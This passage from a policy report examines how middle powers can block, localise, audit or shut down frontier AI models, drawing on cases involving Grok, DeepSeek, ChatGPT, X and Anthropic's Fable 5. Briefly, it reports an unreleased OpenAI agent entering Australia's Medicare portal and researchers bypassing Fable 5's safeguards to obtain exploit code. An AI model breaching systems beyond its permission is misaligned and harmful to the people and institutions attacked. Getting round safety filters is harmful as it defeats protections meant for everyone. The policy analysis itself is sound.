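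The Grok cases involved more serious harm. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, available inside the social network X. In early January 2026, users were making sexualised images of real women and children with it. Malaysia's regulator had already asked the companies for safeguards, and complained that their replies relied mainly on users to report harmful images. On 14 January, a few days after the two blocks began, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, a restriction that applied to users everywhere.

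X's worldwide change followed blocks by Indonesia and Malaysia, but those blocks were not the only pressure on the company. Ofcom had opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on the day X made the change. Even afterwards, reporters found that Grok could still produce such images.

Brazil's dispute with X was the fullest test of a block on a company that openly resisted. X had refused to suspend accounts that the Supreme Court considered a threat to democracy, and had closed its Brazilian office. On 30 August 2024 Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered internet providers to block X until it obeyed, paid its fines and named a legal representative. He also set a daily fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for anyone who used a VPN to reach X. He told Apple and Google to remove X and several VPN apps from their stores, but suspended that order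 within hours.

The block was hard to maintain. Starlink, which belongs to another of Musk's companies, at first refused to apply it. On 18 September X came back for many Brazilians after it moved its traffic to Cloudflare, a network company, where it shared addresses with many other sites. Blocking those addresses would have cut off the other sites too, so the telecoms regulator needed Cloudflare's help to isolate X. Soon afterwards X gave in, suspending the accounts and naming a representative. The fines came to 28.6 million reais (about $5 million), and the court let X return on 8 October.

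None of these governments seems to have made access to the model itself a condition for lifting a block. A block can even make an audit harder, because local researchers lose the ordinary accounts they would use to test the service.

### How DeepSeek stayed online in Italy

On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to, and had removed its app from the Italian app stores. The authority found the reply unsatisfactory and announced in a press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (Garante Privacy, 2025), that it was blocking DeepSeek. But the order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante Privacy, 2025), records that the website still worked and that existing users could still log in.

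The order told two companies in China to stop processing Italians' data. They had not named a representative in the EU, so the authority had nobody there to pursue. It then wrote to an association of internet providers, although the largest Italian providers were not members. Longo explains in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the authority could not demand a block because Italian law provided for blocks against copyright infringement and illegal betting, but not in privacy cases. The association said it was willing to talk but blocked nothing.

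A country can have many internet providers operating in its territory and still lack the legal power to order them to block a service. An AI safety law would need to give the regulator explicit power to order a block and specify the grounds for doing so.

A second Italian regulator, the AGCM, got further with a more modest demand. The AGCM polices competition and consumer rights, and it investigated whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can invent facts. DeepSeek had told another Italian authority that it was not in the Italian market, but it negotiated with the AGCM for months about its Italian users. In December 2025 the AGCM accepted DeepSeek's promises and made them binding. PPC Land reports that DeepSeek agreed to show its terms in Italian to anyone with an Italian internet address, display a permanent warning below the chat box, and add another warning to answers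 on medical, legal and financial questions. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) describes the result as the chatbot's first country-specific version.

DeepSeek also promised to make its models invent fewer facts by filtering its training data, training the models further and giving them access to current information. Unlike an Italian warning label, these changes could benefit users in other countries. But PPC Land points out that DeepSeek only has to report that it has taken these measures, not show that the error rate fell. Fang Liang of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told the South China Morning Post that the warnings were easy to add but the technical improvements were harder to guarantee.

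The AGCM closed two similar cases, against France's Mistral and the Turkish company behind Nova AI, according to Reuters' *Italy closes antitrust probes into AI firms after commitments on ‘hallucination’ risks* (2026). If DeepSeek breaks its promises, the regulator can fine it up to €10 million, and repeated breaches can lead to a suspension of up to 30 days. Italy might then struggle to collect the fine or block the website, as in the Garante's case.

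### What the 2023 ban did to Italian programmers

Economists have studied Italy's ChatGPT ban in some detail, but their results are out of date. When the ban began, ChatGPT was only four months old and programmers relied on AI far less than they do today.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares 1,786 users in Italy, who had lost access to ChatGPT, with 6,407 users in Austria and France, who had not. The study takes the change in the Italian users' activity after the ban and subtracts the change in the other two countries. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all three countries equally.

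They reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50 percent on 3 and 4 April, the first two business days of the ban, and then recovered. They measured output as the chance that a programmer published a new version of a piece of software on a given day. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, that chance fell by 1.2 percentage points from about 2.4 percent. The Italian sample had fewer than a thousand such programmers, so the fall amounts to roughly a dozen fewer people publishing software each day. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did the programmers who listed no organisation.

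The two economists replaced that paper the following year with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. This time they found no significant change in overall output. Italian programmers did resolve fewer bug reports and similar tasks, but the evidence for this weakened once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested.

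Less experienced programmers, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, did more without ChatGPT. They were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days without it, and project owners accepted more of their edits. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they could not recognise, but they cannot rule out that it had just distracted them.

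A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), found an 8.7 percent fall in Italian programmers' productivity during the first week. The amount of work lost to the ban therefore remains uncertain. It may have been small partly because programmers had alternatives. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that used OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout the ban, and the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible.

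Many Italians also looked for ways around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate how Italians would have behaved without it. On 3 April, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above that estimate on a 100-point index of search interest, and they averaged 21 points above over the working week. Because people can search for a tool without using it, the researchers also looked at use of Tor, a free network that hides a user's location. The number of people using Tor's ordinary entry points barely changed, but the number using unlisted ones, which are harder to detect, rose by about 9 percent.

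Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers. A block is therefore likely to work better on offices and hospitals than on people at home, and it will be least effective against someone determined to misuse the model. A sudden ban would also disrupt work more in 2026 than it did in 2023, because many companies now hand whole programming tasks to AI agents.

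### Why courts hesitate to order a worldwide stop

If people can evade a national block, a regulator may want the company to remove the service or material worldwide. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, tried to make X do this in 2024. The case concerned a video, so it is an analogy for AI.

On 15 April 2024 an attacker repeatedly stabbed a bishop during a sermon in Sydney, and an 11-second video of the attack spread online. The regulator ordered X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove 65 posts that contained it. X agreed to hide the posts from Australian internet addresses. The regulator objected that Australians with VPNs could still watch the video and asked the Federal Court to make X hide the posts from everyone.

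In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Geoffrey Kennett of the Federal Court of Australia granted a temporary order on 22 April but refused to extend it on 13 May. He agreed with the regulator that the law was meant to protect everyone physically in Australia, including VPN users. He also accepted that X could reasonably have chosen to remove the posts worldwide, as some other platforms had, but he did not think Australia could reasonably require it. That would let an Australian official decide what people in every other country could see, which would clash with the comity of nations, the respect that states owe to one another's authority. Parliament would have had to clearly give the regulator such a power.

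The judge had practical objections too. Experts for both sides agreed that an American court would not enforce the order, and he wrote that "Courts rightly hesitate to make orders that cannot be enforced". People could still find the video on other platforms.

This was an interim ruling, and no court has given a final one. The eSafety Commissioner dropped the case on 5 June (*Notice of Discontinuance*, 2024) and later settled a parallel tribunal case, according to its *eSafety statement*. *Global content orders* (Svantesson, 2024) had described Australia's record on the geographic reach of such orders as mixed.

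In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order for Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. A federal court in California then blocked enforcement of the order in the United States.

An order to stop a dangerous AI model might fare better on comity. Nobody in Australia is harmed when a viewer in Norway watches a video, but an agent running on a server in Norway can attack an Australian hospital, so a judge could see the order as protecting Australians rather than governing Norwegians. The order would also interrupt millions of harmless uses in other countries, however, and an American court might still refuse to enforce it.

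### Agents abroad and unreleased models

A national block stops people in the country from reaching a service abroad, but it does not stop an agent abroad from accessing systems in the country. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal did not need an Australian account, app or subscription.

The Australian government could refuse foreign connections to its own websites, but Australians travelling or living overseas would lose access, and an agent could get in by renting a server in Sydney. The police could then at least order the Australian hosting company to cut the agent off, but only if they knew about it. Better security on the Medicare portal would have helped more than any block on ChatGPT.

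A government has even less to block when a model is unreleased, because the model has no public website, app or subscriptions. Australia could have blocked ChatGPT in response to the Medicare breach, but OpenAI could have kept testing the unreleased model in its laboratory.

### Open-weight copies

Fast Company Middle East reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026 and then published the full weights. Suppose Brazil later found that criminals were using K3 to attack hospitals. Brazil could order internet providers to block Moonshot's own website. It could also order Brazilian cloud companies to delete their copies of the weights and stop running the model for customers, and forbid banks and hospitals from using K3. If a data centre refused, the police could go there and switch it off.

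These orders would have some effect. The largest open-weight models need expensive specialised chips to run well, so many people use them through a hosting company. A host can recognise an exact copy of K3 by its cryptographic fingerprint, but not one that a customer has altered. A customer can also rent chips in another country.

Ansari finds that retraining a model for a new purpose, known as fine-tuning, can remove its internal safeguards, while controls that a hosting company applies from outside can survive. A host could, for example, keep scanning a customer's requests for signs of an attack. Somebody who runs the model on their own machines has no host, and so avoids those controls as well. Developers and hobbyists also compress models to fit on cheaper hardware, which lets private users run more of them.

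Brazil could not recall copies of the weights that people had already downloaded. Moonshot could take down its download page, but it could not delete a file from a computer in São Paulo, even if Beijing ordered it to. Nobody has a complete list of who holds the weights, and any holder can post them again. The European Commission's power to order a recall under the AI Act has the same limit, as did South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek's app.

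A car recall works because the maker knows roughly who bought the cars and most owners want the fault repaired. The people most likely to misuse K3 have no such reason to give up their copies. The best time to stop a dangerous open-weight model is therefore before its release, which the developer and its home state control.

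## Localisation mandates

A localisation mandate requires a company to bring something into the country, or keep it there, so that police and inspectors have access to it. A block, by contrast, keeps local users away from a model but leaves the servers out of the government's reach. What officials can do under a mandate depends on what the company must bring or keep.

### Four things to keep in the country

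Most existing mandates concern personal data. For AI, a state could also require local logs, local inference or local weights.

| What must be in the country | Audit | Incident report | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data, such as account details and saved chats | Little help | Shows whom an incident affected | No help |
| Logs | Show how the model behaved in use | The best evidence of what happened | No help |
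| Inference for local users | Lets inspectors check the site's security | Leaves recent evidence on local machines | Lets the state stop that copy |
| Weights that the state can read | Lets testers run and examine the model | Lets investigators re-run an event | Lets the state delete that copy |

Logs are the easiest to localise because the developer can keep the originals in the United States and store copies with a local custodian. If a Korean custodian had held logs of the attack on the Seoul hospital, the police would have needed only a Korean warrant. The custodian should receive each entry as the model produces it, so that the developer can't edit the record after an incident. The developer still decides what to record unless the rule specifies it.

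A server has to load a model's weights to run it, so a local inference mandate also puts a copy of the weights in the country. But the developer may encrypt that copy and hold the key abroad. A mandate meant to help auditors would therefore have to require a copy that government testers can open. They could then study the model's inner layers and test it without the developer watching. They would also need suitable chips, the developer's software and a new copy after every update, and they still would not have the training records or the results of failed safety tests.

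None of these mandates would cover an unreleased model that a laboratory runs only abroad, like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

### The case for localisation

Nearly every other channel depends on someone abroad, whether an American prosecutor, an American judge, or a developer that would rather cooperate than lose customers. When the servers are local, the state has full enforcement jurisdiction over them. A judge can authorise inspectors to enter the building, copy logs and seize machines. The inspectors can order staff to explain how the system works or to disconnect it, and can turn off the power themselves if staff refuse. Parliament can give these powers to a safety regulator, which then needs no criminal case, named suspect or matching American offence.

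A large AI data centre contains chips worth billions of dollars, which the state could seize to collect an unpaid fine. This works only if the developer owns the chips, and often a cloud company owns them instead.

India has shown that a middle power can enforce a mandate on large American companies. In 2018 its central bank told payment companies to store data on Indian transactions only in India, so that its supervisors would always have access to it. In 2021 it barred Mastercard and American Express from signing up new Indian customers because they had not complied. It lifted both bans in 2022, once it was satisfied that they were complying. But India is a huge market, and payment records are much easier to move than a frontier model.

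Local servers could also protect the supply of AI. *Import Imperatives*, Leicht's essay on how middle powers should buy frontier AI, points out that a country cannot stockpile AI capability as it can oil. When computing power is scarce, a developer may use it for training or for customers at home and leave foreign customers short. A country can avoid such a shortage much more easily if it has enough computing capacity within its borders.

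### What police might find in the building

Suppose Brazilian police raid a data centre in São Paulo that runs a closed American model. If the weights are encrypted and the key is in California, the seized drives are useless to an auditor. Some chips can keep a model encrypted even while it is running, so the building's owner cannot read it. Turning off the machines also wipes their working memory, which may hold the most recent evidence of what an agent was doing. The police may have to choose between stopping the model quickly and finding out what it did.

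The staff may not be able to help either. Many of them look after cooling, cables and broken disks, while engineers abroad install new versions of the model and hold the passwords. Those engineers could lock the system during a raid. In 2015 tax investigators with a warrant entered Uber's office in Montreal. Staff alerted the headquarters in San Francisco, which remotely logged off the office's computers, and the investigators left without evidence.

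A developer could also quietly serve Brazilians from another country. Cloud companies routinely move requests between sites when one is busy or broken. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so sending a request to Virginia, some 7,600 kilometres away, and back adds at least 76 milliseconds. But a large model often takes several hundred milliseconds to begin its answer, and that time varies, so inspectors could easily miss the extra delay. They would do better to compare the Brazilian site's electricity use and internal records with the number of Brazilian requests.

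The developer's home state can also give orders about a model that runs abroad. In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to DW, Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic would therefore have had to cut off its British users even if Fable 5 had been running in a data centre in Manchester.

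### Who runs data centres outside the United States

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States to find out how often such rival claims could arise. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", then took the details from news articles, government announcements and industry reports. The search, which ended in the third quarter of 2024, found projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment.

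The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there. They first gave that label to a list of well-known companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Huawei and Alibaba, then checked each case by hand and removed the label where the company had supplied only money or hardware.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
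|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects account for about half of the investment because they are the biggest. The US share of investment could be anywhere from 48 to 84 percent, depending on how many of the unidentified operators are American. Richardson and colleagues also say that projects run by foreign companies account for about 53 percent of the investment, but that total includes Chinese companies' data centres in China. Without those, the share is about 49 percent.

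The review then estimates how much of the world's computing capacity the US government could claim authority over. It starts with an industry estimate that 54 percent of capacity is in the United States and adds 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent, for a total of about 76 percent. The total is rough because it uses investment as a stand-in for computing power. The data is also more than two years old and came from a search for "sovereign" projects, so ordinary commercial data centres may differ.

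Richardson and colleagues stress that a state can claim authority over a model without controlling it. Suppose a French judge orders an American cloud company to preserve a model in Paris, while Washington orders the company to delete it. France controls the building's doors and electricity. The United States has power over the company's executives, who can have the passwords changed and the files erased from California. The CLOUD Act also lets it demand data stored in France. France could probably control who enters the building, but not what stays on the machines.

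Hiring a local operator would remove only some of this dependence. The chips were American-designed in every AI project where the researchers could identify them.

### What developers offer to host locally

Since the review, developers have begun to offer governments more local hosting. Chatham House reports that the one-gigawatt Stargate complex in Abu Dhabi is to be OpenAI's first abroad, under its OpenAI for Countries programme of government partnerships. Leicht finds that most such deals are limited in scope and not designed to supply a whole economy. A technology agreement between Britain and the United States came closer to what Leicht recommends, but it stalled.

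Some data residency offers cover only storage. OpenAI has let business customers keep their saved conversations in Europe since 2025, and has since added several Asian countries and the UK. A company in Tokyo can therefore store its chats in Japan even if the model that answers them runs abroad. This helps a Japanese court obtain the records, but it does not help a minister stop the model.

Since August 2025, Google has sold a version of its Gemini models that runs on hardware in the customer's own data centre, even without an internet connection. A government that buys it has a copy of the weights on site and can turn that copy off at any time, but it has no right to open or copy the model.

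None of the deals that Chatham House or Leicht describes lets the host government's own testers inspect frontier weights. A country that wants that access has to use an open model. Switzerland has built one, Apertus, which the public can inspect, but auditing it reveals nothing about the closed American models that people in Switzerland use.

### Britain's proposed shutdown power

British MPs have proposed using local data centres for an emergency stop. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, told the Commons on 2 June 2026 that the UK lacked the "sovereign capability to pull the plug" in an AI emergency (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). Sobel had worked with the campaign group ControlAI on new clause 12, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven other MPs from several parties backed it.

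UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the text. It would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre runs. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- something has compromised the security or operation of important computer networks
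- an AI system caused the problem or contributed to it
- the problem poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. Data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, set up secure communications with the government and hold regular exercises. Operators that failed to do so would commit a crime, and the government could then enter and turn off the systems itself. The High Court could cancel such government measures or award compensation.

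The clause applies to an AI system only if a data centre makes it available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. So the minister could not use the power against an unreleased model that escaped while its developer was testing it in a British data centre.

The Commons debated the clause on 16 June and passed the bill without it. MPs also voted by 255 to 77 against requiring the government to publish a strategy on foreign technology (UK Parliament). In September, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea of a shutdown power in the House of Lords (TechRadar, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The Lords defeated the government twice on the bill in October, but those votes concerned regular reviews of the law and a register of hostile foreign powers (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile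 states, peers warn*). The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November. Four days later the bill was still going through Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and the shutdown power remained a proposal.

Part 4 of the bill would already let ministers give directions to regulated companies for reasons of national security, which might be enough in some emergencies. New clause 12 would mainly add preparation for a shutdown. Cutting the mains supply would not stop a data centre quickly, because it usually has batteries and diesel generators that can run it for a day or more. The minister would need somebody inside who knows which machines to turn off and has practised doing it.

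### A shutdown in practice

Suppose the clause were law and criminals were using AI agents to hack hospitals and an electricity company. The agents run on a closed American model that the developer serves from a data centre near London, as well as from Dublin and Virginia. The hospitals are already turning patients away, so the minister has grounds to act.

The minister first has to decide how much to turn off. If the operator can tell which machines run the model, the minister can order the operator to stop only those machines and leave the rest of the building working. Within minutes, the agents on those machines stop mid-task and the London copy no longer responds to users.

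The copies in Dublin and Virginia keep running. The developer's network may handle the shutdown as an ordinary fault and reroute British requests, including the criminals', to Dublin. To prevent this, the minister would need help from the developer or the Irish government, or a national block, which the criminals could evade with a VPN. Any passwords the agents have already stolen still work, and any malicious software they left in the hospitals is still there. The shutdown would be far more effective if the attack depended on machines that existed only in London.

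Lawful users also lose access to the London copy. Unless the developer moves them to Dublin, this may cut off the security teams trying to get the criminals out. Anthropic's decision to turn off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June frustrated customers across the cybersecurity industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A hospital with no other model ready would have to protect its network by hand during a severe attack.

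If the operator cannot find the machines running the model in time, the minister may have to close the whole data centre, which could also stop unrelated payroll systems, hospital records and bank payments. According to UK Parliament's record of the June debate, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told MPs that Amazon and Microsoft have 70 to 80 percent of the UK's public cloud market and that the government does not track how much its own departments depend on them. A minister could therefore order a shutdown without knowing which public services would fail. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted British banks and the tax authority's website.

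### What localisation would cost

A one-gigawatt complex like the one in Abu Dhabi, running all year, would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity, roughly a fifth of what New Zealand consumes. A country of New Zealand's size would need a much smaller complex, but it would have to build enough capacity for its busiest hour, because a strict mandate would prevent the developer from sending extra requests abroad. If demand in that hour were three times the average, two-thirds of the chips would be idle on average. Without the mandate, a developer with data centres around the world could send the extra requests to countries where most people are asleep.

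Projects also run late. In the review by Richardson and colleagues, 12 percent of projects had suffered a serious setback, such as a delay, a cancellation or trouble finding customers. The share was 30 percent in Malaysia, 27 percent in Ireland, and 25 percent in France and the Netherlands, where environmental rules often held up planning.

While the country waits for a building or for chips, its companies have to use older models. Leicht argues that even a small gap in capability could put a country's firms at a disadvantage to foreign rivals. The delay could also make hospitals less safe. A hospital that obeys the mandate would have to wait before it could use the newest model to find flaws in its software, while a criminal could use the same model at once through a VPN.

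The strongest objection to making developers hand over readable weights is that the weights could be stolen. Every additional copy gives thieves another building, network and set of employees to attack. Someone who steals the weights can run the model anywhere, and the developer cannot cut them off, so a mandate meant to make a model easier to stop could make it impossible to stop. The developer would also have to trust the host government not to use the weights for its own intelligence agencies. The US government might forbid the transfer, since it used its export-control powers to stop foreigners from even using Fable 5. A secure test site where local auditors can examine the model but cannot copy it would be safer.

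In a small market, running a model locally may cost more than the developer can earn there. An AI data centre with its chips costs very roughly $50 million per megawatt, so a modest 20-megawatt site would cost about $1 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, that comes to $200 million a year before electricity. A developer that earns $100 million a year in the country would rather leave than build, unless several developers could share the site through a cloud company. Some trade agreements would also forbid a localisation mandate.

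A country in this position could require every large developer to keep copies of its logs locally, since storage is cheap, but require local inference only for hospitals, power companies and other essential services. Leicht suggests that countries also keep a less advanced model from a developer in an allied country as a fallback. If a hospital ran an open-weight fallback on its own machines, staff could keep working when a minister or a foreign government turned off the more advanced model.

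## Whether a threat to exclude a model is credible

If a developer refuses an audit, a government's last serious threat is to keep the model out of the country. The developer then has to decide whether access to the market is worth undergoing the audit, and whether the government would really go without the model.

The developer complies if its profit from the market exceeds the cost of compliance plus the cost of the concessions it expects to make elsewhere. Profit here means revenue from local customers minus the cost of serving them. It excludes the cost of training the model, which the developer has already paid. The cost of compliance includes engineers' time, computing power for the testers and any sales lost while a release is delayed. The developer expects to make concessions elsewhere because other governments will ask for whatever the first one gets.

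A middle power's threat to exclude a model is credible if exclusion would prevent more harm than the country would suffer from losing the model and from retaliation. Exclusion prevents only part of the harm a model can do, because AI agents running on it abroad, and criminals using it there, can still attack the country. The loss from going without the model depends on how much better it is than the best model people in the country can still use. Retaliation includes tariffs, export controls and any other penalties the developer's home state imposes in response.

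The threat works only if the state is willing to ban the model and the developer would rather comply than be excluded. A developer that would give in to a real ban has no reason to comply if it doesn't expect the state to impose one. If the state is willing to impose a ban but the developer would rather leave than comply, the state bans the model and the developer leaves.

### A hypothetical with one state, then five

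Suppose a rich country of about 50 million people demands a yearly audit from an American developer. The figures here are invented. The developer makes $300 million a year in the country. The audit would cost it $100 million, and it expects ten other countries to demand their own audits at $40 million each.

Officials estimate that the model has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a serious incident, which would cost $50 billion, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. Excluding the model would prevent half of that harm. Local businesses would lose $2 billion a year by switching to weaker models, and American tariffs would cost $1.2 billion.

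Suppose five such countries make the demand together and accept one shared audit. Four of the ten countries that worried the developer are now in the group, which leaves six outside it. Total retaliation stays at $1.2 billion, assuming Washington would limit a larger dispute because it would also hurt American companies. The last column of the table adds a rival model that is almost as good and whose developer has accepted the audit. Switching to it would cost each country only $200 million.

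| Hypothetical, $ million a year | One state | Five states | Five states with a rival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit from the market | 300 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Cost of compliance | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Concessions expected elsewhere | 400 | 240 | 240 |
| **Would the developer comply to stay?** | No (300 < 500) | Yes (1,500 > 340) | Yes (1,500 > 340) |
| Harm that exclusion prevents | 500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
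| Loss from going without the model | 2,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Retaliation | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| **Would exclusion be worth it?** | No (500 < 3,200) | No (2,500 < 11,200) | Yes (2,500 > 2,200) |

On these figures, pooling the markets of two countries would be enough to change the developer's choice. Pooling does much less for the governments, because each new member brings losses as well as protection. Without a rival model, the five countries together are further from having a believable threat than one country alone.

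Even with the rival model, a single country would not carry out the threat, since it would lose $1.4 billion to prevent $500 million of harm. Four countries acting together would break even and five would come out ahead, but only because they would split the damage from US retaliation. If the United States imposed $1.2 billion of damage on every member, no group would be large enough to break even.

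A good substitute matters at least as much to the credibility of a threat as a large market. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that countries can get Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier very cheaply. These would be good enough for some uses, but a government that excluded an American model because its developer refused an audit would look inconsistent if it then adopted a model whose training records it also could not see. A government can also reduce its loss from exclusion by excluding the model only from hospitals and power companies. It may also carry out one threat at a loss so that developers believe the next one.

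### How often developers hold models back

Ministers worry that developers will leave before anyone threatens to exclude them. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), measures how often that has happened across 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers looked for models that reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, or never, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

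Developers delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, the figure Smith cited against British regulation, but these almost never included the best model of the day. The UK never had to wait for the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by ability. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European programmers could already use the model through its programming interface. Meta held back the most, delaying or withholding about 26 percent of its releases in the EU. Delays have become rarer, and no public release came late to either market in the first five months of 2026.

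The study attributes 56 of its 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Most of the regulatory delays came from the EU's data protection law, especially as it applies to training on personal data (Figueiredo, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, 2026). The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything.

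These attributions are tentative. A company that is late with a product has an obvious reason to blame regulators in public, and the researchers relied on public sources. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The study does show that developers put up with European privacy law, and some fines, to serve European customers, but it cannot show what they would do if a government demanded an audit before release.

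### The suspension of June 2026

GovAI suggests that American national security decisions may now obstruct European access more than European regulation does. The main evidence is what happened to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the company received the export-control directive against foreign users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered even its own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so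 it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models kept running.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. It nevertheless built a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

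American organisations regained access first. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos for a group of companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

The United States attached conditions when it lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also promised to give American officials expanded early access to test new models before release. The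 United States, as Anthropic's home country, carried out the shutdown and secured these commitments within 18 days.

A middle power could not have done this, but the episode still changes what it stands to lose by excluding a model. A country can lose access to a model overnight without having regulated anything, so the access it would give up was never certain. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to rely more on its own AI. A country that builds alternatives for that reason also loses less if it carries out its own threats.

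### The dispute between Reynolds and Byrne

The British government's dependence on American models has made it wary of regulating them. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of frontier models before release. He told the BBC that Britain might legislate and find it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also thought no country could pass such a law alone, and that having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the developers but no rules. Officials feared that creating a regulator could lose the UK's AI Security Institute its early access to American models.

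Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Byrne chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had published its own proposals, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), three weeks earlier. *Guardrails for growth* lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any statutory power to access models, any requirement to report incidents and any power to stop a model.

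Byrne's reply concerns what Parliament may legally do, and few lawyers would dispute it. Reynolds was talking about the consequences of legislating. The release record gives him limited support, because the EU has much stricter rules than Britain and has waited only once for the leading model. Avoiding regulation has not guaranteed access either. Britain had no frontier AI law, yet Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays reports that the White House stopped British officials from testing advanced American models before reversing the decision.

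The officials' fear that the AI Security Institute will lose access to models is more reasonable than the fear that Britain will lose the products. A developer that withdrew its chatbot from Britain would lose customers there, but it could stop inviting British testers without losing any sales, and might even release its model sooner. A statutory duty to allow tests would solve this problem, provided that the developer would rather comply than leave the British market.

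### Whether a developer can comply in one market only

How much a developer expects to concede elsewhere depends on whether it can limit its concessions to one country. Companies often follow EU rules worldwide because a single standard is cheaper than several, which is known as the Brussels effect. Schwab and colleagues trace the disagreement over whether this effect will hold for AI models to Christoph (2026) and Iradukunda (2025).

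Christoph thinks companies can follow AI rules in one market without applying them elsewhere, and contrasts these rules with the EU's data protection law. That law made companies rebuild the systems that collect and store personal data, and after that, keeping a weaker system for other countries saved them nothing. Companies can write a risk assessment for European customers without that kind of rebuilding.

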